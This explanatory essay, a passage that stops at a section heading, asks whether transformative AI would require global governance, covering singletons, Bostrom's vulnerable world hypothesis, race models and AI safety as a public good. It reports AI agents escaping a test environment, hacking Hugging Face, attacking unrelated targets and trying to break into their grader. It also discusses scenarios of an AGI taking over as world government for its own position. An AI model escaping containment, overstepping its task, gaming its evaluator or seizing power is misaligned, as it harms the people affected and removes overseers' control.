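# Whether transformative AI would make global governance necessary, and how a global authority could avoid locking in a bad outcome

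## What is being asked, and the forms a global authority could take

The idea of world government, a single political authority over all of humanity, is old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) traces it from ancient Chinese, Indian and Graeco-Roman thought, through Dante, who wanted a universal emperor to judge disputes between kings, to the atomic scientists who lobbied after Hiroshima for international control of atomic energy. Advanced artificial intelligence has revived it. Some writers argue that AI is too dangerous, or will shift too much wealth and power, for states to manage separately. Others answer that an authority strong enough to manage AI could make a bad order permanent. The two questions are therefore whether transformative AI would make global governance necessary and how a global authority could avoid a bad lock-in. A lock-in is an event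 that largely settles some important feature of the long-run future that was previously uncertain.

The argument reached the United Nations in September 2026. In July, the AI company OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 21 September, 22 leaders, speaking for 20 countries and the European Commission, issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that neither the United States nor China supported it. On 22 September, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). On 23 September, the heads of OpenAI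 and its rival Anthropic asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common testing standards.

The two sides were hardly talking about the same thing. The leaders asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution with a few limited functions, and nobody on their list proposed a world state. Global governance covers all arrangements by which decisions bind or guide actors across the world, including ones as limited as shared standards. A world government is a global authority that makes binding decisions and can enforce them against states. An argument for global governance may therefore not support a world government.

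### The basic terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks at least as well and as cheaply as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. (Trump wants "super intelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence" as the name for the whole technology, a much looser use.) An intelligence explosion is very rapid AI progress driven by AI systems that do AI research. The arguments below depend heavily on whether one happens and how fast, because that affects how far the leading developer could pull ahead.

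Compute means the specialised chips and processing power that developers use to train and run AI. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and anyone who has them can run it, given enough compute. The two pose different problems for anyone designing an authority, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can look for and count, whereas a thief can copy weights without removing the original.

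### What an authority might have the power to do

The labels given to global bodies are a poor guide to their strength, so it helps to sort them by their powers. The mildest power is sharing information. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), signed on 9 November 2026, six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their model evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository for testing tools and results. The United States and China were not among the first signatories and had no obligation to sign.

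Setting standards goes a step further, because outsiders can then measure conduct against them. The institution that the 22 leaders want states to explore would set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Verification adds the power to inspect, which is politically harder to grant because a state has to let foreigners into places it would rather keep closed. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors already do this for nuclear material, checking that states are not diverting declared material to weapons.

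A global authority could also have the power to stop projects, since an inspector can find a violation and still be unable to end it. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), writing as head of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, called for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems. Aguirre addressed the demand to individual countries, which would license companies and bar those that failed basic safety requirements from their markets. A global authority with the same power could order a training run to stop anywhere in the world. If a state refused, the order's effect would depend on the sanctions or force behind it.

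A global authority could also own AI systems itself. At the UN General Assembly, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed that countries pool money and compute to build an advanced open-source model together, so as not to depend on a great power, according to 정 (2026), in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*, a report on a Korean news site. Such joint ownership would give its members a capability but very little authority over anyone else, because rivals could keep building their own systems and anyone could use the open weights. Ownership becomes a governing power when the owner can keep others from having the technology, or when its system is so far ahead that theirs hardly matter.

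The most extreme form of global authority would have a monopoly of force. In 1946, Albert Einstein proposed a world government that would settle conflicts by judicial decision and have "the sole disposition of offensive weapons", under a constitution approved by governments and nations.

These powers range roughly from weak to strong, but a body could have a stronger one without the weaker ones. Macron's consortium, for example, would own a model without inspecting anyone. An inspectorate could also operate for decades without ever owning a model.

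### Why a treaty body is not a world government

The institution in the leaders' call, with standards and inspectors, would fall far short of a world government as the international lawyer Richard Falk defines it. In Falk's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a world government has at minimum compulsory third-party settlement of all disputes under law, complete disarmament of states and regions, a global legislature with means of enforcement, and some form of central leadership. An AI treaty body on the usual pattern would have none of these. It would deal only with disputes about AI, leave states their armies, and bind only the states that had joined. It also could not stop a member from leaving. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The International Atomic Energy Agency could report the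 matter to the Security Council, but had no means of its own to prevent the test.

Political theorists drew this distinction long before such agencies existed. Hobbes thought leagues between states were lawful and "profitable for the time they last", but he saw much less reason for a sovereign over states than for one over individuals. Kant feared that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism", and preferred a federation that would secure each state's freedom without acquiring the powers of a state. In the modern version, Anne-Marie Slaughter describes global governance as collective regulation "without coercion", carried out through networks of officials from different countries.

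The border blurs when ultimate authority is divided by subject. The philosopher Thomas Pogge has proposed giving central bodies with powers of enforcement the last word on some matters and states the last word on others. An AI agency that could halt a training run in any country and compel obedience would be a government in Pogge's sense, but only over that matter. A world state, at the top of the range, is also looser than its reputation suggests. Alexander Wendt, an international relations theorist who expects a world state, holds that it could exist without collectivising culture, the economy or local politics, and would need neither a single UN army nor one leader whose decisions are final.

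Jebari and Adler's *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (2025) defines a "world system of governance" by its effects: much less risk of war between states, an authority that states accept as legitimate for resolving conflicts, and much easier cooperation. Both a voluntary union of sovereign states and a centralised world state could qualify. This definition is reasonable for the paper's purpose, which is to estimate the risk of human extinction. It is less useful for assessing the risk of abuse of power, because a union that members can leave and a state with all the weapons go wrong in very different ways.

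### Bostrom's singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a more abstract concept. A singleton, according to Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers would include:

1. the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy;
2. the ability to control, in practice, the main features of whatever it rules over, such as taxes and the division of territory.

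This definition doesn't specify who decides, or by what procedure. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton, provided it had the two powers. So could a superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten or thwart. Bostrom adds that such a machine might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise leaving people alone. A singleton can also contain many different agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does.

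A singleton could also exist with nobody in charge. One example is a moral code that requires its followers to treat each other better than outsiders. While few people follow it, an outsider loses little by ignoring it. Once enough people follow it and can monitor and enforce compliance, outsiders do better by joining, and each new member strengthens the incentive for the remaining outsiders. The code could become universal without a ruler imposing it. Bostrom counts the result as a singleton only if the code prescribes enough to produce coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour at the level of world society. The EA Forum's entry on the term says more simply that humanity has to behave roughly like a coherent agent.

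Bostrom argues that all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that many independent powers may be unable to solve. World government is just one type of singleton. A government of the whole Earth might not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

The UN Security Council falls some way short of being a coherent agent, even though UN members undertake to carry out its decisions. Any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, so it cannot act against a threat to its authority that comes from one of them. It also cannot levy taxes or allocate the world's territory. In September 2026 it heard pleas for cooperation on AI one day after a permanent member had rejected international control outright.

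A single military hegemon, a state far stronger than any other, is harder to classify. The United States alone had atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949, yet the Soviet Union built its own, and most of the world went on taxing and governing itself. Superior force is not enough if rivals can later catch up. A hegemon would have the first power if it had a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the rest of the world, and used it to keep others from ever catching up. It would also have the second once it could settle the major questions of other countries' affairs, whether or not it annexed them.

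A worldwide ban on some kind of AI development, which every state enforces at home and against defectors abroad, would solve a global coordination problem. It resembles the self-enforcing code, but it is not a singleton, because it controls one activity and leaves taxes, borders, armies and nearly everything else to independent states. Proving that the world needs such a ban therefore does not prove that it needs a singleton. A defender of the singleton would also have to argue that no ban can last among independent states, because a strong state will eventually break it and the others will be unable to respond. That is a claim about how states behave, so the definition of a singleton cannot settle it.

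### Three senses of "necessary"

People who call a global authority necessary may mean that the world needs one to avert catastrophe, as Einstein did about nuclear war. Jebari and Adler make a related case that includes AI. They argue that rivalry pushes great powers to develop dangerous technology with too little care, that mistrust and free-riding keep global regulation weak, and that a world system of governance would ease both problems. If sound, their argument shows that such a system would reduce the risk. Calling the system necessary is a stronger claim, that nothing weaker would reduce the risk enough. Many liberal theorists have denied this about war, poverty and environmental disaster.

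A second meaning concerns the distribution of wealth and power. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores what it calls a tail risk, an unlikely but grave outcome, in which human-level AGI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic and egalitarian institutions. This would be a disaster even if nobody died. The case for a global authority needs two more premises: that justice requires sharing the gains across borders, and that national taxes and voluntary transfers could not do it. Someone who thinks duties of distribution stop at the border will reject the first, however much inequality AI produces. On the same concern, Bostrom suggests that a singleton created before any one group gained a decisive technological lead might have shared the benefits more equally than that group would.

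The remaining sense is a prediction that a global authority is bound to arise, whether or not anyone wants it. Wendt argues that states and peoples struggle for recognition as equals, that ever more destructive weapons make it more dangerous to deny them this, and that only a world state can guarantee recognition by right. Wendt guesses that this will take about 200 years. Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom is more cautious than Wendt, rating the hypothesis more likely true than not. Part of the evidence is the long historical trend from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states. Bostrom also notes that better surveillance could help a singleton to form, while cryptography could hinder some kinds.

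AI could bring about a world government much sooner. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a working note from the research organisation Forethought, describes how the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone having planned it. If the project can align its AGI, meaning make it behave as intended, whoever governs the project controls what the system does. If a large enough intelligence explosion then turns the AGI into superintelligence before others can respond, the project gains a decisive strategic advantage. After that, other states would regain power only if the project chose to give it back. Straus's *AI will create a World Government* (2025) argues that an AGI that improved itself quickly could itself establish a world government, and would probably decide to do so for the sake of stability and its own position.

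Neither of these shows that the outcome is inevitable. Forethought's version depends on how fast and concentrated the intelligence explosion is, which nobody knows, and the note lists ways the process could fail. Competitors might soon catch up. A government could seize a private company that was growing too powerful, and other countries could threaten war, or withhold parts that chipmaking depends on, until they got the model weights. An older objection comes from the realist scholar John Mearsheimer, who holds that oceans make it too hard for any state to project the force needed for global dominance. Jebari and Adler reply that long-range drones, space-based systems and cyber warfare have already weakened that barrier.

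This prediction is not an argument for the outcome, since someone could accept every step in Forethought's note and still be appalled by the result. If it is right, the choice would be about who controls the first AGI project and on what terms, rather than whether to have a global authority, and it would have to be made before the project succeeded.

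## The argument from catastrophic technology and racing

The argument that the world needs a global authority to avert catastrophe depends on the claims that some technology will eventually threaten civilisation and that separate states cannot control it. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) develops both claims in detail for technology in general, with AI as one of several cases. Models of races between developers also help explain why people might rush to develop a technology they know is dangerous.

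### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot uninvent a technology, so if the urn holds a black ball and research continues, someone will eventually draw it.

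Nuclear weapons were a grey ball, because a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through metal between two sheets of glass. The physicists who discovered this might keep quiet, but others would soon rediscover it. A government could close physics departments and confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious would destroy many cities.

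The hypothesis itself is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

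1. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it almost impossible for an individual or small group to do something that nearly everyone condemns.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital national security interests are at stake.
3. Actors have a wide range of motives. Many of them pursue money, power or status, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

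Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. Humanity's survival so far does little to settle the question, because the hypothesis is about technologies that people have not yet invented.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

The glass-and-metal bomb, or "easy nukes", is an example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes too easy for individuals or small groups. The threshold for "too easy" depends on how much damage they could do. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky, low-yield nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a germ that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years. Bostrom's remedy is preventive policing, which means stopping people before they act. Global governance is also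 needed if some states refuse to police their own populations.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. An example is "safe first strike", an alternative Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, so whichever superpower struck first would survive more or less unharmed. This type of vulnerability calls for global governance because the states themselves are the danger. Domestic policing does not help, and might even worsen conflict between states by making them more effective.

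A Type-2b vulnerability arises when a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage that adds up to devastation. In the "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is so sensitive to carbon dioxide that ordinary emissions cause 15 or 20 degrees of warming. The solution is again global governance, which would make every state adopt the necessary rules. Close surveillance would add little, because emissions build up slowly and the authorities can punish polluters afterwards.

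Type-0 covers hidden dangers that even well-coordinated actors would overlook. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment starts turning ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Neither policing nor global governance is a direct remedy. More careful risk assessment could help, as long as less careful people did not then run the same experiment.

AI could belong to more than one of these types. A model that taught any user to make a pandemic virus would create a Type-1 vulnerability. Bostrom puts a race to superintelligence under Type-2a, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to someone more reckless. He compares it to an imagined version of the Manhattan Project in which scientists find a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion will ignite the atmosphere, and need ten years to rule it out.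 The project's leaders would want to wait but would fear that Hitler would not. An AI disaster would be Type-0 only if the developers would have gone ahead even without rivals. A global authority could remove the rivalry, but it could still make that mistake itself.

### The case for surveillance and global governance

Bostrom considers other ways to reduce the risk before turning to surveillance. He argues that halting all invention would be a catastrophe in itself. Developers can slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but if destruction stays easier than defence, this only buys time. Changing people's motives would achieve surprisingly little against Type-1 dangers. Halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastating civilisation with a new weapon would take one determined user or thousands, and a factor of two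 is small compared with that uncertainty.

That leaves much stronger policing and much stronger global governance. Bostrom illustrates the first with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to AI systems. If the AI detects something suspicious, a human officer reviews the feed and can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom estimates that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output. That would be about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people, and he thinks savings on ordinary crime could more than cover it.

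Bostrom chose the Orwellian name deliberately. He does not recommend building the system or judge whether its benefits outweigh its dangers. Ubiquitous surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its will on every part of life, and a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even a system on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism". Bostrom suggests reducing the danger by requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can operate, but leaves open how well this would work.

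The global governance needed under this argument is also narrower than a general world government. It would have to prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction and regulate the most dangerous technologies, but it could leave states to disagree about everything else. Bostrom notes that a single superpower strong enough to impose emergency measures on everyone would satisfy this argument, so the governance would not even have to be legitimate.

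States might prefer to wait until a black ball appears before acting. Bostrom replies that treaties and surveillance systems take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours. This is a good reason to prepare early, but his conclusion is still conditional. Policing and global governance are necessary if the goal is a *general* ability to survive black balls of every kind. A particular technology may have a less drastic remedy, and Bostrom himself suggests starting with partial measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories. To show that AI makes a global authority necessary, someone would have to show that partial measures fail for AI.

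### How risk grows with the number of actors

One reason they might fail is that the world needs every capable actor to hold back. Suppose that each of 20 actors has a 5% chance of committing a ruinous act. The chance that a given actor refrains is 0.95, the chance that all 20 refrain is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and the chance that at least one acts is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

With 100 actors, the total chance would be over 99%. To bring the total for 20 actors back down to 5%, each one's chance would have to fall to about 0.26%.

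This calculation assumes the actors are independent, meaning that one actor's choice gives no information about another's. If all 20 would act in the same circumstances, the chance of disaster would be 5%. If each would act only in circumstances where all the others held back, it would be 100%. AI developers are not independent, because they read the same research, hire each other's staff and respond to the same scares. Shared caution makes the 64% too high, but a race has the opposite effect, because one developer's recklessness makes the others more likely to be reckless too.

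The actors in this calculation may be malicious, careless or unlucky. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a similar problem arises when everyone means well. In one example, 20 countries could each cool the Earth by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen judge that the risks outweigh the benefits, but one disagrees and releases them. The outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, which in a large group is probably too high.

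In their model, each agent estimates an initiative's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the initiative worthwhile. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is 58% with five agents and 97% with 20. The formula is the same as before, but the 16% now comes from honest error and shrinks as the initiative gets worse. Well-meaning agents are therefore less likely to pursue a ruinous initiative than a mildly bad one, though this is reassuring only if their judgement is reasonably good.

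Less coercive measures than policing can also reduce honest error. Agents can pool what they know, take a majority vote, or act only if their estimate exceeds a higher threshold. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together, and the moratorium held until they agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in 1975. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when the danger crosses borders, deferring to national law only moves the problem to the level of countries, because the most optimistic country will permit what the others forbid. The curse also works in reverse when a single member can block a decision, as a permanent member of the Security Council can. The most pessimistic judgement among those with a veto then prevails, and the group does too little. A global authority that needed unanimity would therefore replace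 a bias towards action with a bias towards inaction.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* rejects the advice to conform. Bostrom and colleagues accept that history partly supports such critics, since much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries wanted to stop. They reply that past societies were usually far too deferential, so the curse may have corrected that fault. The case for restraint is strongest where a single error could be irreversible.

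### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers who understand the danger but still cut corners on safety. Each of *n* teams has a level of capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

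A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than disaster. Teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ. When μ is high, skill largely decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is the added risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until gain and cost are equal, at

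*s* = μ/(*en*).

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. Adding teams raises this chance because a team that is unlikely to win is also unlikely to suffer from its own recklessness. Greater enmity raises it too, since losing is then worse for each team.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap between the top two matters. Call it Δ. The leader sets its safety at Δ/*e* (or at 1, if the gap is larger than *e*), which is just low enough that the runner-up gains nothing by cutting further. A leader with a narrow lead takes almost no precautions. With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

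| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble. But if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can slightly reduce the risk, since only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

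These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes one decisive AI and leaves out agreements between developers, whereas real developers release a series of systems and can make agreements. The model is more useful for identifying what would lower the risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust and sharing technology, all of which can happen without a world government.

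### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies described much the same pressure in *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research might push capabilities beyond human understanding or control, and said that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting a deliberate pace for AI development.

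On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within hours.

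Amodei also argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China's, because beyond that point projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. This closely resembles the leader's rule in the race model, where a team can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. If the lead is a few months, domestic coordination allows a slowdown of only a few months, and a longer one requires an agreement with China.

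What company leaders say about their own industry may be self-serving. Berkowitz quotes David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, who dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government and said that otherwise the proposal would look like a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they bind. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race is dangerous, but noted that Amodei's company was winning it and objected to letting the industry police itself. Sacks's dare is a weak test of sincerity, because a developer in a race would refuse to slow down alone whether or not it was sincere. Karpf's objection supports public oversight, which could be national or global.

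The promises have proved hard to turn into a common rule. In December, Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reported that the two companies were exchanging data on how fast their models were improving, but disagreed about how to measure the improvement and when to slow down. In the race model, exchanging this data without an agreement could increase the danger, since each side would learn how close the other was. If the companies did reach an agreement, they could use the data to check each other's compliance.

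### Could defence keep pace with attack?

The urn metaphor treats each invention as a separate, unexpected draw, but in practice people develop protective technologies alongside dangerous ones. Bostrom accepts that the metaphor needs correcting and suggests imagining elastic bands between the balls, so that drawing one pulls others along with it. A vulnerability can also close again once protection becomes affordable. He replies that some dangers may never have an affordable defence, however advanced the technology.

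The evidence from AI-enabled cyberattacks in 2026 is worrying but falls well short of Bostrom's threshold. Dawn Song wrote in a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier* that tests show AI agents can now find and exploit weaknesses in real software. Amodei relates that when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could seize the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

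Even that would be less than 1% of a year's world output, whereas devastation in Bostrom's sense means losing more than half of world output for over a decade. Defenders also have some advantage in software, because they can use the same AI to find weaknesses and a single repair can protect millions of machines. But they have to install the repair before someone attacks, and no comparable repair exists for a human body exposed to a new virus. The cyber evidence shows that AI can make serious attacks cheap and that developers can lose control of their agents. Whether AI is a black ball depends much more on biology, weapons and superintelligence, where a first failure might be too large to learn from.

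### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous for the winner that it is a trust dilemma instead. Each state would rather hold back if the other does, and races only if the other races. Mutual restraint is then stable, because neither state gains by breaking it.

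Which game the states are playing depends on how dangerous they think winning would be. Suppose a state values a joint pause at 0, winning safely at 1 and catastrophe at −9. If it expects its rival to pause and is sure it would win by racing, it gains from racing only when it puts the chance of catastrophe below 10%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly models two states for which the costs of winning can exceed the benefits.

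*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is gloomier, finding that universal acceleration is the only equilibrium under its conditions. It points out that model weights are easy to copy, that developers can train models covertly and that no global authority can enforce a deal. It also suggests that leaders may treat falling behind as a certain, immediate loss and catastrophe as only a possible future one, and so race even when the risk ought to deter them.

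The companies' statements fit a trust dilemma fairly well, since their staff and leaders ask for a way to slow down together. The governments' statements fit it less well, since neither the US nor China sounded as if it were waiting only for assurance that the other would stop. *Tech leaders to UN* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said at the Security Council in September that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures. China's ambassador called for open-source models and for every country's right to choose its own technology.

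How strong an authority would have to be depends on whether the race is a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, inspectors who could show each side that the other was holding back might be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would cheat even if it trusted its rival completely, so the authority would need penalties that outweigh the gain from cheating. *The Manhattan Trap* doubts that any realistic commitment between states could change the pay-offs when they believe their survival is at stake. If so, states would be least likely to accept an enforcer in a prisoner's dilemma, where one is most needed.

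### Could states do the policing themselves?

In Bostrom's argument, states would do most of the policing themselves, each monitoring its own population. Global governance would be needed to deal with any state that didn't. If a single germ could kill billions, even one state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares such a state, however well governed it might otherwise be, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

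For AI, dividing the work between national governments and the UN may be enough for now. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, quotes Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who wants governments to handle whatever they can and the UN to concentrate on cross-border problems, such as monitoring AI incidents. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, says in the same article that the power to slow the race lies with "a handful of AI companies and the few governments that host them".

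If that is right, only a few states matter. If two governments each have a 5% chance of letting a disaster happen, the total risk is just under 10%, whereas with 20 governments it is 64%. Two governments could also negotiate directly, without an authority over the other 190 or so. This would work only as long as dangerous AI stayed expensive to build and hard to steal. Once many countries could train such systems, or someone had published the weights of one, national policing would be only as effective as it was in the least careful state.

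## AI safety as a global public good

Economists say that states neglect dangers that threaten everyone because protection from such dangers is a public good. A public good is non-rival, meaning one person's use of it leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can keep others from benefiting. The textbook example is a lighthouse, which guides every passing ship, including those whose owners paid nothing. A global public good has these features for the whole world. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give the examples of a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war.

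Goods with only one of the two features have other names. A satellite network is a club good, because its owner can shut people out even though an extra user takes nothing from the others. Ocean fish are a common good, because anyone can catch them but no two people can catch the same fish. Safety from an AI catastrophe has both features. A technique that kept a superintelligence under human control would protect people in Bolivia as much as people in California, whoever had paid for the research.

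### Why states contribute too little

Suppose that each of *n* states can pay a cost *c* to contribute, and that each contribution gives a benefit *b* to every state, including the one that paid. If *k* other states contribute, a state that holds back receives *kb*, and a state that joins them receives (*k* + 1)*b* − *c*. Joining changes its pay-off by *b* − *c*, however many others contribute. So when

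*b* < *c* < *nb*,

each state does better by holding back, although all of them would be better off if everyone contributed.

To take invented numbers, suppose that 20 states could each spend $10 billion a year on AI safety, and that each contribution is worth $2 billion to every state. If all contribute, each receives $40 billion in benefits and ends up $30 billion ahead. A state that drops out saves $10 billion and loses only $2 billion in benefits, so it ends up $38 billion ahead while the others fall to $28 billion. If every state reasons this way, none contributes or gains anything. Six states could still gain $2 billion each from a programme of their own. But the other 14 would get $12 billion each for free, and any of the six could gain another $8 billion by leaving.

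Governments solve this problem at home by taxing people. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), points out that no world government can tax states, so an international arrangement has to give them their own reasons to join and comply. International law can lack even simple duties, such as reporting an outbreak. When SARS broke out in China, the authorities kept it secret. They had no legal obligation to report it, because the international health regulations of the time required reports only of plague, cholera and yellow fever.

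Free-riding is not inevitable, because some states have much more at stake than others. A state may well pay for a good alone if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. If the cost exceeds any single state's benefit but not their combined benefit, states have to share it. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might supply some AI safety out of self-interest, for example by enforcing standards that suit them, but warn that acting separately could also intensify the race between them.

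### How separate efforts combine

The game above adds contributions together. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares this total-effort rule with two others. For a weakest-link good, the amount everyone gets is the smallest individual contribution, as with a chain. For a best-shot good, it is the largest, as when many people try for a single prize and one success is enough.

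Hirshleifer finds that voluntary provision falls short by less than usual for weakest-link goods and by more than usual for best-shot goods. A state that neglects its link weakens its own protection as well as everyone else's, but a state that leaves the best shot to others may lose nothing. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people play such games in sequence, and the results strongly matched the theory.

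Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applies the same distinctions to states and is more hopeful about best shots. One example, according to Anomaly's (2009) review of the book, is a missile system for diverting an asteroid, which a single country might have good reason to build alone. The two views are compatible. A rich state may pay for a best-shot good because it wants the good, but it will spend only what the good is worth to it, which may be much less than what it is worth to the world.

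Barrett also considers goods that depend on mutual restraint, where all states would gain if none did a certain thing, but each would prefer to be the exception. With shared standards, by contrast, states mainly need to make the same choice. Sweden, for example, switched to driving on the right in 1967 to match its neighbours, and treaty penalties weren't needed to make it do so.

### Smallpox and the ozone layer

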